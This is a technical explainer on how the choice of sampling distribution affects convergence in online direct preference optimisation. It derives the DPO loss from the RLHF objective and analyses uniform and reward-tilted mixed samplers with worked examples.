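# How the sampling policy affects the convergence of online direct preference optimisation

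## From reward models to DPO, and from fixed data to online data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the winner more probable relative to responses like the loser. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were using to turn raw language models into assistants.

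The original version of DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Online versions generate and label new responses during training. The sampler is the distribution these responses come from, or a pair of distributions, one for each response in a pair. The choice of sampler affects how quickly training converges, how many labels it needs, and sometimes which model it produces.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, π(y|x). The math applies to each prompt separately, so we can omit x and write π(y).

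### RLHF with a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that already gives passable answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. All later training started from the resulting model. It also served as the reference policy, π_ref, which is the fixed model that later training penalises the policy for moving away from.

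About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is a quick way to collect them.

From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number r(y). Nobody ever tells the network what the right number is. It sees only which response won, so it needs an assumption about how numbers turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

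P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to about 88%. The reward model r is fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change it, a property that DPO relies on.

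The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement (InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), but it rules out cycles in which people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real preferences can violate the model, which affects the policy that training converges to.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. It looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = average of r(y) over responses y from π − β KL(π‖π_ref)

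Here KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because optimising a policy hard against a learned reward will lead it to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. They maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score well.

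### The optimum, and the DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. (A longer derivation, with every line of algebra written out, appears in the online textbook by Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.) For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) ( r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) )

Define a candidate policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

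π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is the normalising constant: it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substitute this for r(y) in J. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

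Suppose three responses are possible, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving β to 0.5 weakens the penalty, and they become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero under any β, whatever its reward.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text. PPO gets around this by climbing J step by step from samples. Rafailov and colleagues found another way around it. Z depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it, so when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, the two β log Z terms cancel:

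r(y) − r(y′) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. So the expression can go straight into the loss for fitting a reward model, with a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over labelled pairs:

L(θ) = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

The quantity β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward. As Lambert stresses, DPO still fits a reward model, but that model is the language model itself, with rewards computed from its log-probabilities. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards at the optimum are about −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is below the true reward by β log Z, about 0.77, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

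*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) measures how far training is from the optimum using the reward-gap error δ(y, y′), the true reward difference between two responses minus their implicit reward difference. At the optimum, this error is zero for all pairs.

DPO greatly simplifies training in practice. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and ordinary software can compute the exact gradient of its loss for any batch of pairs. Lambert reports that Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and several generations of the open Tülu models used DPO or a variant of it.

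### What DPO loses along with the reward model

RLHF and DPO aim at the same π*, but they learn from different responses.

RLHF uses responses from two distributions. People label pairs of responses drawn from one distribution. The other is the current policy, from which PPO draws responses for the reward model to score without new human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, for example, used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. DPO uses only the distribution of labelled pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on summarisation, only PPO trained on additional unlabelled prompts.

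The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain responses outside its dataset, but their probabilities still change during training, because neural networks generalise and probabilities must sum to one. The loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, and Lambert describes how training often widens that margin by lowering the probability of both, the loser's more. The lost probability has to go to other text, possibly text that no labeller has judged. It is unclear how much harm this does in practice, though Lambert counts it among the possible reasons why online methods can outperform plain DPO.

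The responses in the dataset often come from a model other than the one being trained. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, divide the resulting mismatch into two gaps. The first exists before training, between the model that wrote the responses and the model that will learn from them. The second opens during training as the policy changes. To check for the initial gap, they used GPT-2 Large as the policy and measured the log-probability it assigned to its own summaries and to some written by PaLM 2 S, a Google model. PaLM's summaries were clearly less probable. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses before DPO narrows the initial gap but doesn't address the one that opens during training.

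RLHF also has this problem. Its reward model is trained on one distribution of responses but scores the outputs of a policy that keeps changing. PPO always trains on current responses, but the reward model's scores for them may be wrong.

### Offline, online, on-policy and iterative training

The obvious repair is to label new pairs as training goes along. Most versions of online DPO fit one loop, which starts with the policy equal to π_ref:

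1. Draw a batch of prompts and, for each prompt, two responses from the sampler.
2. Have the labeller pick the better response in each pair.
3. Take one or more gradient steps on the DPO loss for these pairs.
4. If the sampler depends on the policy, update it to match the new policy. Return to step 1.

One pass through the loop is a round. Training is *offline* if all the sampling and labelling happens before the first gradient step, and *online* if labelling continues during training. It is *on-policy* if the responses come from the current policy. *Iterative* DPO is online DPO with few, large rounds, so the policy takes many gradient steps before the sampler is updated to match it.

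Online and on-policy training usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A sampler that mixes the current policy with another source, for example to try responses the policy would rarely produce, is online but off-policy. A team can also draw responses from the starting model, label them all and then train. These data are on-policy for the first gradient step and slightly stale after that. Papers use these terms loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy and recommends generating a batch of them before training as a less demanding compromise. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which collect data in batches are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

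It is more useful to treat offline and online training as two ends of one scale. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this scale by s, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Fully online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and the paper's "semi-online" runs use s = 5, 10 or 100. Larger values are convenient because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

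*MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, is typical of methods that use large rounds. It splits the prompts into K equal subsets. For each subset in turn, it freezes the policy, samples pairs of responses, labels them with a reward model and trains on the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues instead draw fresh pairs for every gradient step. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round ends with the policy that minimises the DPO loss on the whole new batch.

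Going online also changes how the objective depends on the policy's parameters. In offline DPO, the parameters appear only in the loss. In RLHF, they enter only through sampling, because the current policy generates the responses that the reward model scores. In on-policy DPO, they enter through both, so a complete derivative would include their effect on which pairs are sampled. Guo and colleagues omit that part and treat the sampled pairs as fixed data.

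Some implementations also refresh the reference policy, which changes the target. If each round reaches its optimum exactly and the result becomes the next round's reference, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) after the first round and to π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β) after the second, where π_ref is the original reference. After K rounds, the effective penalty has shrunk from β to β/K. Lanchantin and colleagues keep the reference fixed in some runs and refresh it in others, so "online DPO" covers both.

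### Who supplies the labels

Theorems usually assume a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In practice, an automatic labeller usually replaces people inside the training loop, because people are slow and expensive.

Guo and colleagues prompt a second language model, PaLM 2-L, to choose the better response. They present the two responses in both orders and average the answers, since such judges tend to favour a response because of its position. PaLM 2-L agreed with human choices between 69% and 73% of the time on their three tasks. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, though on different material.

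A reward model can do the same job. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) presents the standard form of iterative DPO as fitting a preference model to the offline pairs, using it to label new samples, and then running DPO on them. This brings back RLHF's two distributions, the one the reward model is trained on and the one it labels. All the human information in the new labels still comes from the old dataset, and the reward model may have to score responses unlike any in its training data.

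For mathematics problems with known answers, Lanchantin and colleagues check each final answer with a program and pair a randomly chosen correct response with a randomly chosen incorrect one. They skip prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, because these provide no pair. For open-ended requests, they score the responses with a reward model and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

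Pairing the best response with the worst departs from the theory in two ways. First, the candidates are on-policy, but the selected pair is not an ordinary draw of two responses, so the selection rule is effectively part of the sampler. Second, the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, whereas a Bradley–Terry labeller would sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. If one response is always preferred to another, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.

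Developers of open models have not settled how much preference training needs the model's own responses. The Tülu 3 dataset, from late 2024, mixed completions from the model being trained into a larger pool from other models, on the view that training should act on text the model would write. A year later, the datasets for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the winning responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the losing ones from a tiny one, Qwen 3 0.6B. According to Lambert, the reasoning was that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. The two responses therefore come from different sampling distributions, neither of which is the policy being trained.

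### Rates of convergence, label counts and endpoints

Results about samplers are often stated as convergence rates. Let e_t be the error after t steps, such as the largest reward-gap error over all pairs. Convergence is linear if each step multiplies the error by at most some constant c below one, so that e_(t+1) ≤ c·e_t. (Despite the name, the error falls exponentially.) Convergence is quadratic if each step's error is at most a constant C times the square of the previous error, so that e_(t+1) ≤ C·e_t². With c = 0.5, C = 1 and an initial error of 0.1, the largest errors these bounds allow are as follows.

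| Step | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.00000001 |

Linear convergence at this rate needs 24 steps to get below the error that quadratic convergence reaches in three. Each quadratic step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. This advantage depends on a small enough initial error. With C = 1 and an initial error of 2, the quadratic bound grows to 4 and then 16, so it does not guarantee convergence.

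Shi and colleagues use "step" to mean one step of gradient descent, while Kim and colleagues use it to mean a round with a fresh batch of labels and a complete fit. Both papers prove linear convergence for some version of DPO, but their results measure different things.

How fast training converges, how many labels it needs and what policy it ends with are separate questions, and a sampler can do well on one and badly on another. Shi and colleagues study speed, mostly assuming that the algorithm knows the exact loss and its gradient, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. Kim and colleagues study the number of labels and assume that each round finds the minimum of its loss, however many gradient steps that takes. Sampling uniformly from all possible responses is reasonable with unlimited labels, but with a real language model nearly all of those responses would be gibberish, and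 labelling them would provide very little useful information.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent π*, and every pair has some chance of appearing, then with unlimited labels training ends at the same minimum, π*, whichever sampler is used. Without the first two conditions, there may be no policy that fits all the pairs at once. Reducing the error on some pairs can then increase it on others, and the pairs the sampler produces most often carry the most weight.

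## How the sampling distribution enters the DPO gradient

The DPO loss weights each pair of responses by the probability that the sampler draws that pair for comparison. The same weights appear in the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, and in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which governs how fast training converges near the optimum.

### The loss and its gradient

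Suppose the sampler draws one response from π_s1 and the other, independently, from π_s2. Two different responses y and y′ can come up in either order, so the probability of the pair is

w(y, y′) = π_s1(y) π_s2(y′) + π_s1(y′) π_s2(y)

Let p(y, y′) be the probability that the labeller prefers y, and let h(y, y′) be the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. The policy's implied prediction that y wins is then σ(h). With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is

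L(θ) = −Σ w(y, y′) [ p log σ(h) + (1 − p) log σ(−h) ]

The sum counts each pair of different responses once. It leaves out cases where both draws give the same response, because there is nothing to learn from them. Shi and colleagues analyse the same loss in different notation.

The derivative of log σ(h) is 1 − σ(h), and that of log σ(−h) is −σ(h). The derivative of the bracket is therefore p(1 − σ(h)) − (1 − p)σ(h), which simplifies to p − σ(h). This gives

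∇L(θ) = −Σ w(y, y′) [ p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′)) ] ∇h(y, y′)

Each pair contributes the product of its sampling probability, the difference between the true and predicted preference probabilities, and ∇h, the gradient of the implicit reward gap with respect to the model's parameters.

That response is simplest in a table, where every response y has its own adjustable score θ_y and π_θ(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). Raising θ_y by a small amount raises h(y, y′) by β times that amount, so gradient descent changes the score of y in proportion to

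β Σ_y′ w(y, y′) [ p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′)) ]

A response's score rises if its average win rate against the opponents drawn by the sampler is higher than the average the policy predicts. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the rule in this form in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

The earlier example shows the effect of the weights. Its three responses, A, B and C, have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. Training starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero and every predicted preference probability is 50%. The true probabilities are 73% for B over A, 73% for C over B and 88% for C over A. The table compares the first step under two samplers, with score changes per unit of learning rate.

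| Sampler | w(A, B) | w(A, C) | w(B, C) | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.129 | +0.069 | +0.060 |
| Uniform | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.136 | 0 | +0.136 |

Uniform and on-policy sampling give gradient steps in different directions. Under uniform sampling, B's win over A and its loss to C cancel, and C gains as much as A loses. On-policy sampling mostly pairs B with A, so it raises B slightly more than C, even though C is the best response.

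### Why no gradient passes through the sampler

On-policy DPO treats the sampled pairs as fixed data, although their weights w depend on θ. Shi and colleagues express this in the loss with a stop-gradient operator, which keeps the value of w but sets its derivative to zero. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same operator to define an online version of identity policy optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss instead of a logistic one.

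Differentiating through the sampler would add a second term to the gradient, the sum of each pair's loss times the gradient of its weight. This term reduces the loss by changing which pairs are sampled, without improving the prediction for any of them. Even with perfect predictions, the average loss is 0.69 for a pair whose responses are equally likely to win, but 0.37 for a pair in which one response wins 88% of the time. The extra term would therefore push the policy towards responses whose comparisons are easy to predict, whatever their rewards. At π* the ordinary gradient is zero but the extra term generally is not, so training would move the policy away from π*.

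Freezing the sampler has a further justification for IPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient then points in the same direction as the self-play gradient, which trains a policy to beat a frozen copy of itself subject to a KL penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets the same update as an ordinary policy gradient computed from groups of two responses. The match with self-play fails for DPO even when only two responses exist, unless the labeller prefers each equally often.

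An algorithm can also stop the gradient only through the part of the sampling that depends on the policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) minimises an IPO loss on pairs drawn from a fixed uniform distribution. It compares both responses in each pair with a third, which it samples from the current policy with the gradient stopped.

Freezing the sampler means that on-policy DPO does not descend a single fixed function, because every update changes the weights and so defines a new loss. The training loss can rise while the policy improves, for instance if the policy starts to produce pairs that are closer in quality, whose labels are harder to predict.

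### How much a pair can teach

Differentiating the gradient once more, with the weights still fixed, gives the Hessian. In the table of scores it is

H = β² Σ w(y, y′) σ′(h(y, y′)) (e_y − e_y′)(e_y − e_y′)ᵀ

Here e_y is the vector with a one in position y and zeros elsewhere, and σ′(h) = σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). Each pair adds non-negative curvature in a single direction, which raises y's score and lowers that of y′. For a fixed sampler, the loss is therefore convex in the scores, and every local minimum is global.

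The weight of a pair is β² w(y, y′) σ′(h). The factor σ′(h) is 0.25 when the policy predicts that both responses are equally likely to be preferred, about 0.10 at an implicit reward gap of 2, and about 0.018 at a gap of 4. Suppose the implicit gap is too small by 1. At an implicit gap of 0, the policy predicts 50% when the true probability is 73%, so the gradient reflects an error of 23 percentage points. At an implicit gap of 4, it predicts 98.2% when the true probability is 99.3%. The error is then 1.1 percentage points, so the signal is about 20 times weaker.

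A pair therefore contributes little to the gradient if the sampler rarely draws it, or if the policy confidently predicts the right winner, even if it has the wrong margin. If the policy confidently predicts the wrong winner, the gradient is still strong, because the gap between p and σ(h) is then close to its maximum.

A log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, approximates a language model more closely than a policy that stores a separate score for each response. For log-linear policies, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the Hessian of a single pair as β² σ′(h) v vᵀ, where v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Near-duplicates have almost the same features, so comparing them adds almost no curvature even if the sampler draws them constantly. A neural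 network's Hessian has an additional term, which involves the second derivatives of h and can make the loss non-convex. This term is multiplied by p − σ(h), so it shrinks as the predictions become accurate.

### Responses the sampler never draws

A response that can never appear in a pair has zero weight in the loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that the loss therefore does not determine a unique policy. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all sampled responses by one common factor and distributing the remaining probability over the unsampled responses in any way. The loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of sampled responses, so the common factor cancels.

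Suppose that the sampler in the three-response example draws only A and B. Minimising the loss then requires B to be about 1.36 times as probable as A. It places no requirement on C, so all of these policies fit the comparisons perfectly:

| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 | |
| 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | the true optimum, π* |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | |

These solutions all have the same loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues describe this as a flat plateau in the loss, which occurs when the reference policy can produce responses that the sampler cannot. Calandriello and colleagues also observe this, and note that some of the solutions give the sampled responses arbitrarily small probabilities.

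The solution that training reaches depends on where it starts and how it updates the policy. In the table of scores, gradient descent from the reference policy never changes C's score, and it subtracts from A's score whatever it adds to B's. It ends with probabilities of about 0.38 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.10 for C. This raises the RLHF objective J from 0.50 to 0.61, but the optimum is 0.77, and the whole shortfall comes from giving C the wrong probability.

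C's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.104 in this run because the probabilities have to sum to one. According to a theorem by Kim, Bai and colleagues, a gradient step leaves the probability of an unsampled response unchanged. For a softmax table, this is true of the score but only approximately true of the probability.

To rule out flat directions, the sampler must draw every response, and its comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through others. If it compares A only with B, and C only with D, the loss fixes the ratio within each pair but not the ratios between pairs. The sampler need not produce every pair, however. Comparing A with B and B with C also determines the reward gap between A and C, because reward gaps add under the Bradley–Terry model.

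Real language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, although decoding rules that cut off unlikely words can do so. The practical problem is a near-zero weight. If C appears once in a million pairs, the loss still has a unique minimum, but the loss is so flat around it that training may never reach it. A response that the sampler could have drawn but didn't is absent from a finite dataset, just like one outside the sampler's support. Kim, Bai and colleagues see this as an argument for online training, because new rounds can add responses that the original data lacked. Whether they do depends on the sampler, and an on-policy sampler seldom draws responses that have low probability under the policy.

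Shared parameters can fill some of the gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that if rewards and policy scores are both linear in the same small set of features, a handful of responses can determine the optimal policy for all the others. They require the features of those responses to span the feature space. (Strictly, the differences between the features must span it, since comparisons reveal only differences.)

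Generalisation is less orderly in a neural network. Kim, Bai and colleagues used 64 prompts, each with a preferred response, a rejected one, an unrelated one and a light paraphrase of the preferred one. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the unrelated one's probability hardly changed. The paraphrase also became more probable, although it was not in any training pair. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less probable, which they attribute to interference between similar responses in different pairs. This small experiment suggests that training a language model does change the probabilities of unsampled responses, unlike in the tabular case, but not always in the right direction.

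### When every sampler has the same minimum

These ambiguities disappear when the policy is a table of scores, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the sampler gives every response some probability in both draws. At π*, the predicted probability equals the true one for every pair, so every term in the gradient is zero, however the pairs are weighted. Calandriello and colleagues prove that π* is the only solution for any fixed sampler of this kind, and that it remains a stationary point when the sampler follows the policy.

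Samplers can then differ only in how fast training converges to π* and how much noise the finite batches of labels add on the way. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so that direction can be ignored. In the three-response example, the curvature at π* in the flattest remaining direction is about 0.090 for uniform sampling, 0.085 for on-policy sampling and 0.037 for sampling from the reference policy. With the same small learning rate, the slowest part of the error therefore takes more than twice as long to shrink with reference-policy sampling as with either of the others, mainly because the reference policy so rarely draws C.

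## Convergence with exact gradients: uniform and mixed samplers

Shi and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, online DPO with uniform sampling converges linearly and in general no faster. They also designed a mixture of two samplers, one uniform and the other tilted by the model's own implicit rewards. With this mixture, DPO converges quadratically at the same learning rate.

### The setting

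The theorems assume exact gradients and apply to the table of scores described above, with a single prompt and a finite number n of possible responses. Training starts at the reference policy with learning rate 1/(β²n), and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This range of rewards restricts the theorems to problems where the best response beats the worst in at most 73% of comparisons. Many reinforcement learning problems allow rewards to be rescaled freely, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes their scale.

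Different samplers produce gradients of different sizes, so Shi and colleagues multiply each gradient by a sampling coefficient α, which lets them use one learning rate throughout. Let W(y, y′) = α w(y, y′) be the effective weight of a pair, where w is its sampling probability. Substituting the learning rate into the gradient formula shows that one step changes the implicit reward of y by

(1/n) Σ_y′ W(y, y′) [ p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′)) ]

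plus a constant shared by all responses, which has no effect on any gap. For uniform sampling w is 2/n² and α is 2n², so W is 4 for every pair.

Neither β nor the reference policy π_ref appears in this formula, and the implicit rewards always start at zero, so under uniform sampling these rewards follow the same path whatever β and π_ref are. The policy itself does depend on β. An error of δ in the reward gap between two responses produces an error of δ/β in the log of their probability ratio.

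### Uniform sampling: the upper bound

Shi and colleagues proved that after T steps of uniform sampling (DPO-Unif), no reward-gap error exceeds 0.588^T. The proof compares two ways of measuring the error in a pair. The gradient contains the error in probability, p − σ(h), but the theorem concerns the error in reward, δ. The two are related by

p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′)) = s(y, y′) δ(y, y′)

where s is the average slope of the logistic function between the implicit gap and the true gap. The slope is never above 1/4. Suppose for now that it is never below some positive number m either.

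One step changes the error in the pair (y, y′) to

δ(y, y′) − (4/n) Σ_z [ s(y, z) δ(y, z) + s(z, y′) δ(z, y′) ]

Reward gaps add, so δ(y, y′) = δ(y, z) + δ(z, y′) for every response z. Averaging this identity over z and substituting it for the leading term gives

(1/n) Σ_z [ (1 − 4s(y, z)) δ(y, z) + (1 − 4s(z, y′)) δ(z, y′) ]

Each factor 1 − 4s lies between 0 and 1 − 4m. Each step therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 2 − 8m, so the error shrinks if m is above 1/8.

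It remains to find m. The logistic function flattens as gaps grow, so m is safely positive only if the implicit gaps stay small. They stay small only if the errors shrink, which itself depends on m. This slight circularity is resolved by the starting point, where all implicit gaps are zero. Since no true gap exceeds 1, the average slope in the first step is at least 0.231, and that step leaves an error of at most 0.152. After that, no implicit gap can exceed 1.152, where the slope is about 0.182, so each later step multiplies the errors by at most 0.54. This bound is slightly stronger than the published constant, which would allow gaps up to about 1.21.

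Such proofs must bound the implicit gaps. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* criticises the analysis of another preference-learning algorithm for simply assuming that the policy stays near the reference policy. It cites the proofs by Shi and colleagues as evidence that this assumption is not straightforward to verify.

The factor of 2 in 2 − 8m overstates the error because it assumes that both halves of the sum take their worst values at once. Near the optimum, each step multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most 1 − 4σ′(1), or 0.214. Uniform sampling therefore converges linearly, but quickly when the rewards are this close together.

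### Why it can't be faster than linear

The upper bound does not rule out quadratic convergence for uniform sampling, so Shi and colleagues also give a lower bound. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1 and equal reference probabilities. The largest error after T steps is at least γ^T, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the starting point. This holds for every learning rate up to 2/(β²n), twice the usual one, and for every starting point close enough to the optimum at which every pair of different responses has a nonzero reward-gap error.

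The obstacle is the difference in curvature between pairs. Close to the optimum, a pair's error in probability is almost exactly σ′ times its error in reward. In this example, σ′ is 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197 for the pairs with true reward gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Because uniform sampling weights all three pairs equally, it corrects those with smaller gaps more strongly.

With three responses, the error has two independent directions, since a shift shared by all three doesn't matter. At the usual learning rate, each step multiplies the error in one direction by 0.061 and in the other by 0.169. A different learning rate could eliminate the error in either direction, to leading order, but not in both. The best compromise multiplies one by about 0.061 and the other by about −0.061. Each step therefore leaves a fixed fraction of the error, however small the error has become.

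### Mixing two samplers

The remedy is to draw a pair more often where the logistic function is flatter, in exact proportion to 1/σ′. This quantity has a convenient form. Since σ′(x) = σ(x)σ(−x),

1/σ′(x) = (1 + e^(−x))(1 + e^x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x)

Uniform sampling with a coefficient of n² gives the constant 2. The two exponentials come from drawing one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), which tends to pair a good response with a bad one. The probability of drawing y and y′ in either order is then proportional to e^(r(y) − r(y′)) + e^(r(y′) − r(y)), and a suitable coefficient removes the normalising constants.

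Shi and colleagues define two versions. DPO-Mix-R tilts the sampler by the true reward r and is useful mainly for the theory, since an algorithm that knew the true rewards would hardly need preference training. DPO-Mix-P replaces r with the current implicit reward u, which the algorithm can compute.

| Version | Component | One response from | The other from | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Unif | uniform | uniform | uniform | 2n² |
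| DPO-Mix-R | uniform | uniform | uniform | n² |
| | tilted | ∝ e^(r(y)) | ∝ e^(−r(y)) | Σ e^(r(y) − r(y′)) |
| DPO-Mix-P | uniform | uniform | uniform | n² |
| | tilted | ∝ e^(u(y)) | ∝ e^(−u(y)) | Σ e^(u(y) − u(y′)) |

The sums run over all ordered pairs, including a response paired with itself. With exact gradients, the update adds the two components' gradients, each multiplied by its coefficient. A version that samples pairs can choose each component with probability proportional to its coefficient.

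The effective weight of a pair is now 1/σ′, evaluated at the pair's true gap in DPO-Mix-R and at its implicit gap in DPO-Mix-P. This weight is 4 for a gap of 0, about 5.1 for a gap of 1 and about 9.5 for a gap of 2.

DPO-Mix-P needs both its uniform and its tilted component. Suppose that DPO used only the tilted component and doubled its coefficient, so that every pair again started with a weight of 4. The weight of a pair would then be 2(e^x + e^(−x)), which rises too steeply as the gap x grows. In the three-response example, each step near the optimum would multiply the errors in the two directions by −0.061 and −0.169. These are exactly the uniform sampler's factors with the sign reversed, so the doubled tilted component overshoots by the same proportion that uniform sampling undershoots. The mixture averages the two updates, so these errors cancel.

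### How the quadratic bounds follow

For DPO-Mix-R, expand the error in probability around the true gap g:

p − σ(h) = σ′(g) δ − ½ σ″(ξ) δ²

where ξ is some point between the implicit and true gaps. Multiplying by the weight 1/σ′(g) turns the linear term into plain δ. In the update for a pair (y, y′), these linear terms add up to

(1/n) Σ_z [ δ(y, z) + δ(z, y′) ] = δ(y, y′)

which is the entire current error. The step subtracts it, leaving only terms in δ².

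The second derivative of the logistic function never exceeds √3/18 in size, or about 0.096, and σ′(g) is at least 0.1966 because true gaps are at most 1. The ratio of these numbers is about 0.49, and Shi and colleagues round it up to get

e_(t+1) ≤ 0.5 e_t²

where e_t is the largest reward-gap error after t steps. Starting from an error of at most 1, the bound is 0.5 after one step, 0.5³ after two and 0.5⁷ after three. After T steps it is 0.5^(2^T − 1).

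For DPO-Mix-P, the expansion is around the implicit gap h instead, because the weights are 1/σ′(h). The linear terms cancel again, but the constant is slightly worse because implicit gaps can exceed 1. All implicit gaps start at zero, so the first step leaves an error of at most 0.385. Later implicit gaps are therefore at most 1.385, where 0.096 divided by the slope σ′ is about 0.60. The published bound uses 0.611 as the constant, which gives 0.611^(2^T − 1).

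To guarantee an error below one millionth, the bound for uniform sampling needs 27 steps and the bound for DPO-Mix-P needs 5.

### DPO-Mix-P as Newton's method

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so it takes longer steps in directions where the loss is flat. This is normally impractical for a language model, because the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. DPO-Mix-P achieves the effect of Newton's method by choosing pairs that make the Hessian trivial.

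With the sampling coefficient included, the weight of a pair in the Hessian is β² W σ′(h). Under DPO-Mix-P the factors W and σ′(h) multiply to 1, so all pairs contribute equally. The sum over pairs is

H = β² (n I − 1 1ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones. For any change whose entries sum to zero, this matrix simply multiplies by β²n. Its only flat direction is a constant added to every score. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has this single flat direction whenever the sampler gives every response some probability. The gradient has no component along it. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian therefore just means dividing the gradient by β²n, which is what the learning rate 1/(β²n) already does. A step of DPO-Mix-P is exactly a Newton step for the weighted loss with the sampler and its coefficients held fixed.

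The sampler changes after every step, so each Newton step uses a different loss. All these losses have the same minimum, π*, so the steps still target the same policy. DPO-Mix-R uses one loss throughout, and its Hessian equals β²n in every relevant direction at the optimum. Its steps are therefore Newton-like near π* but not at the start.

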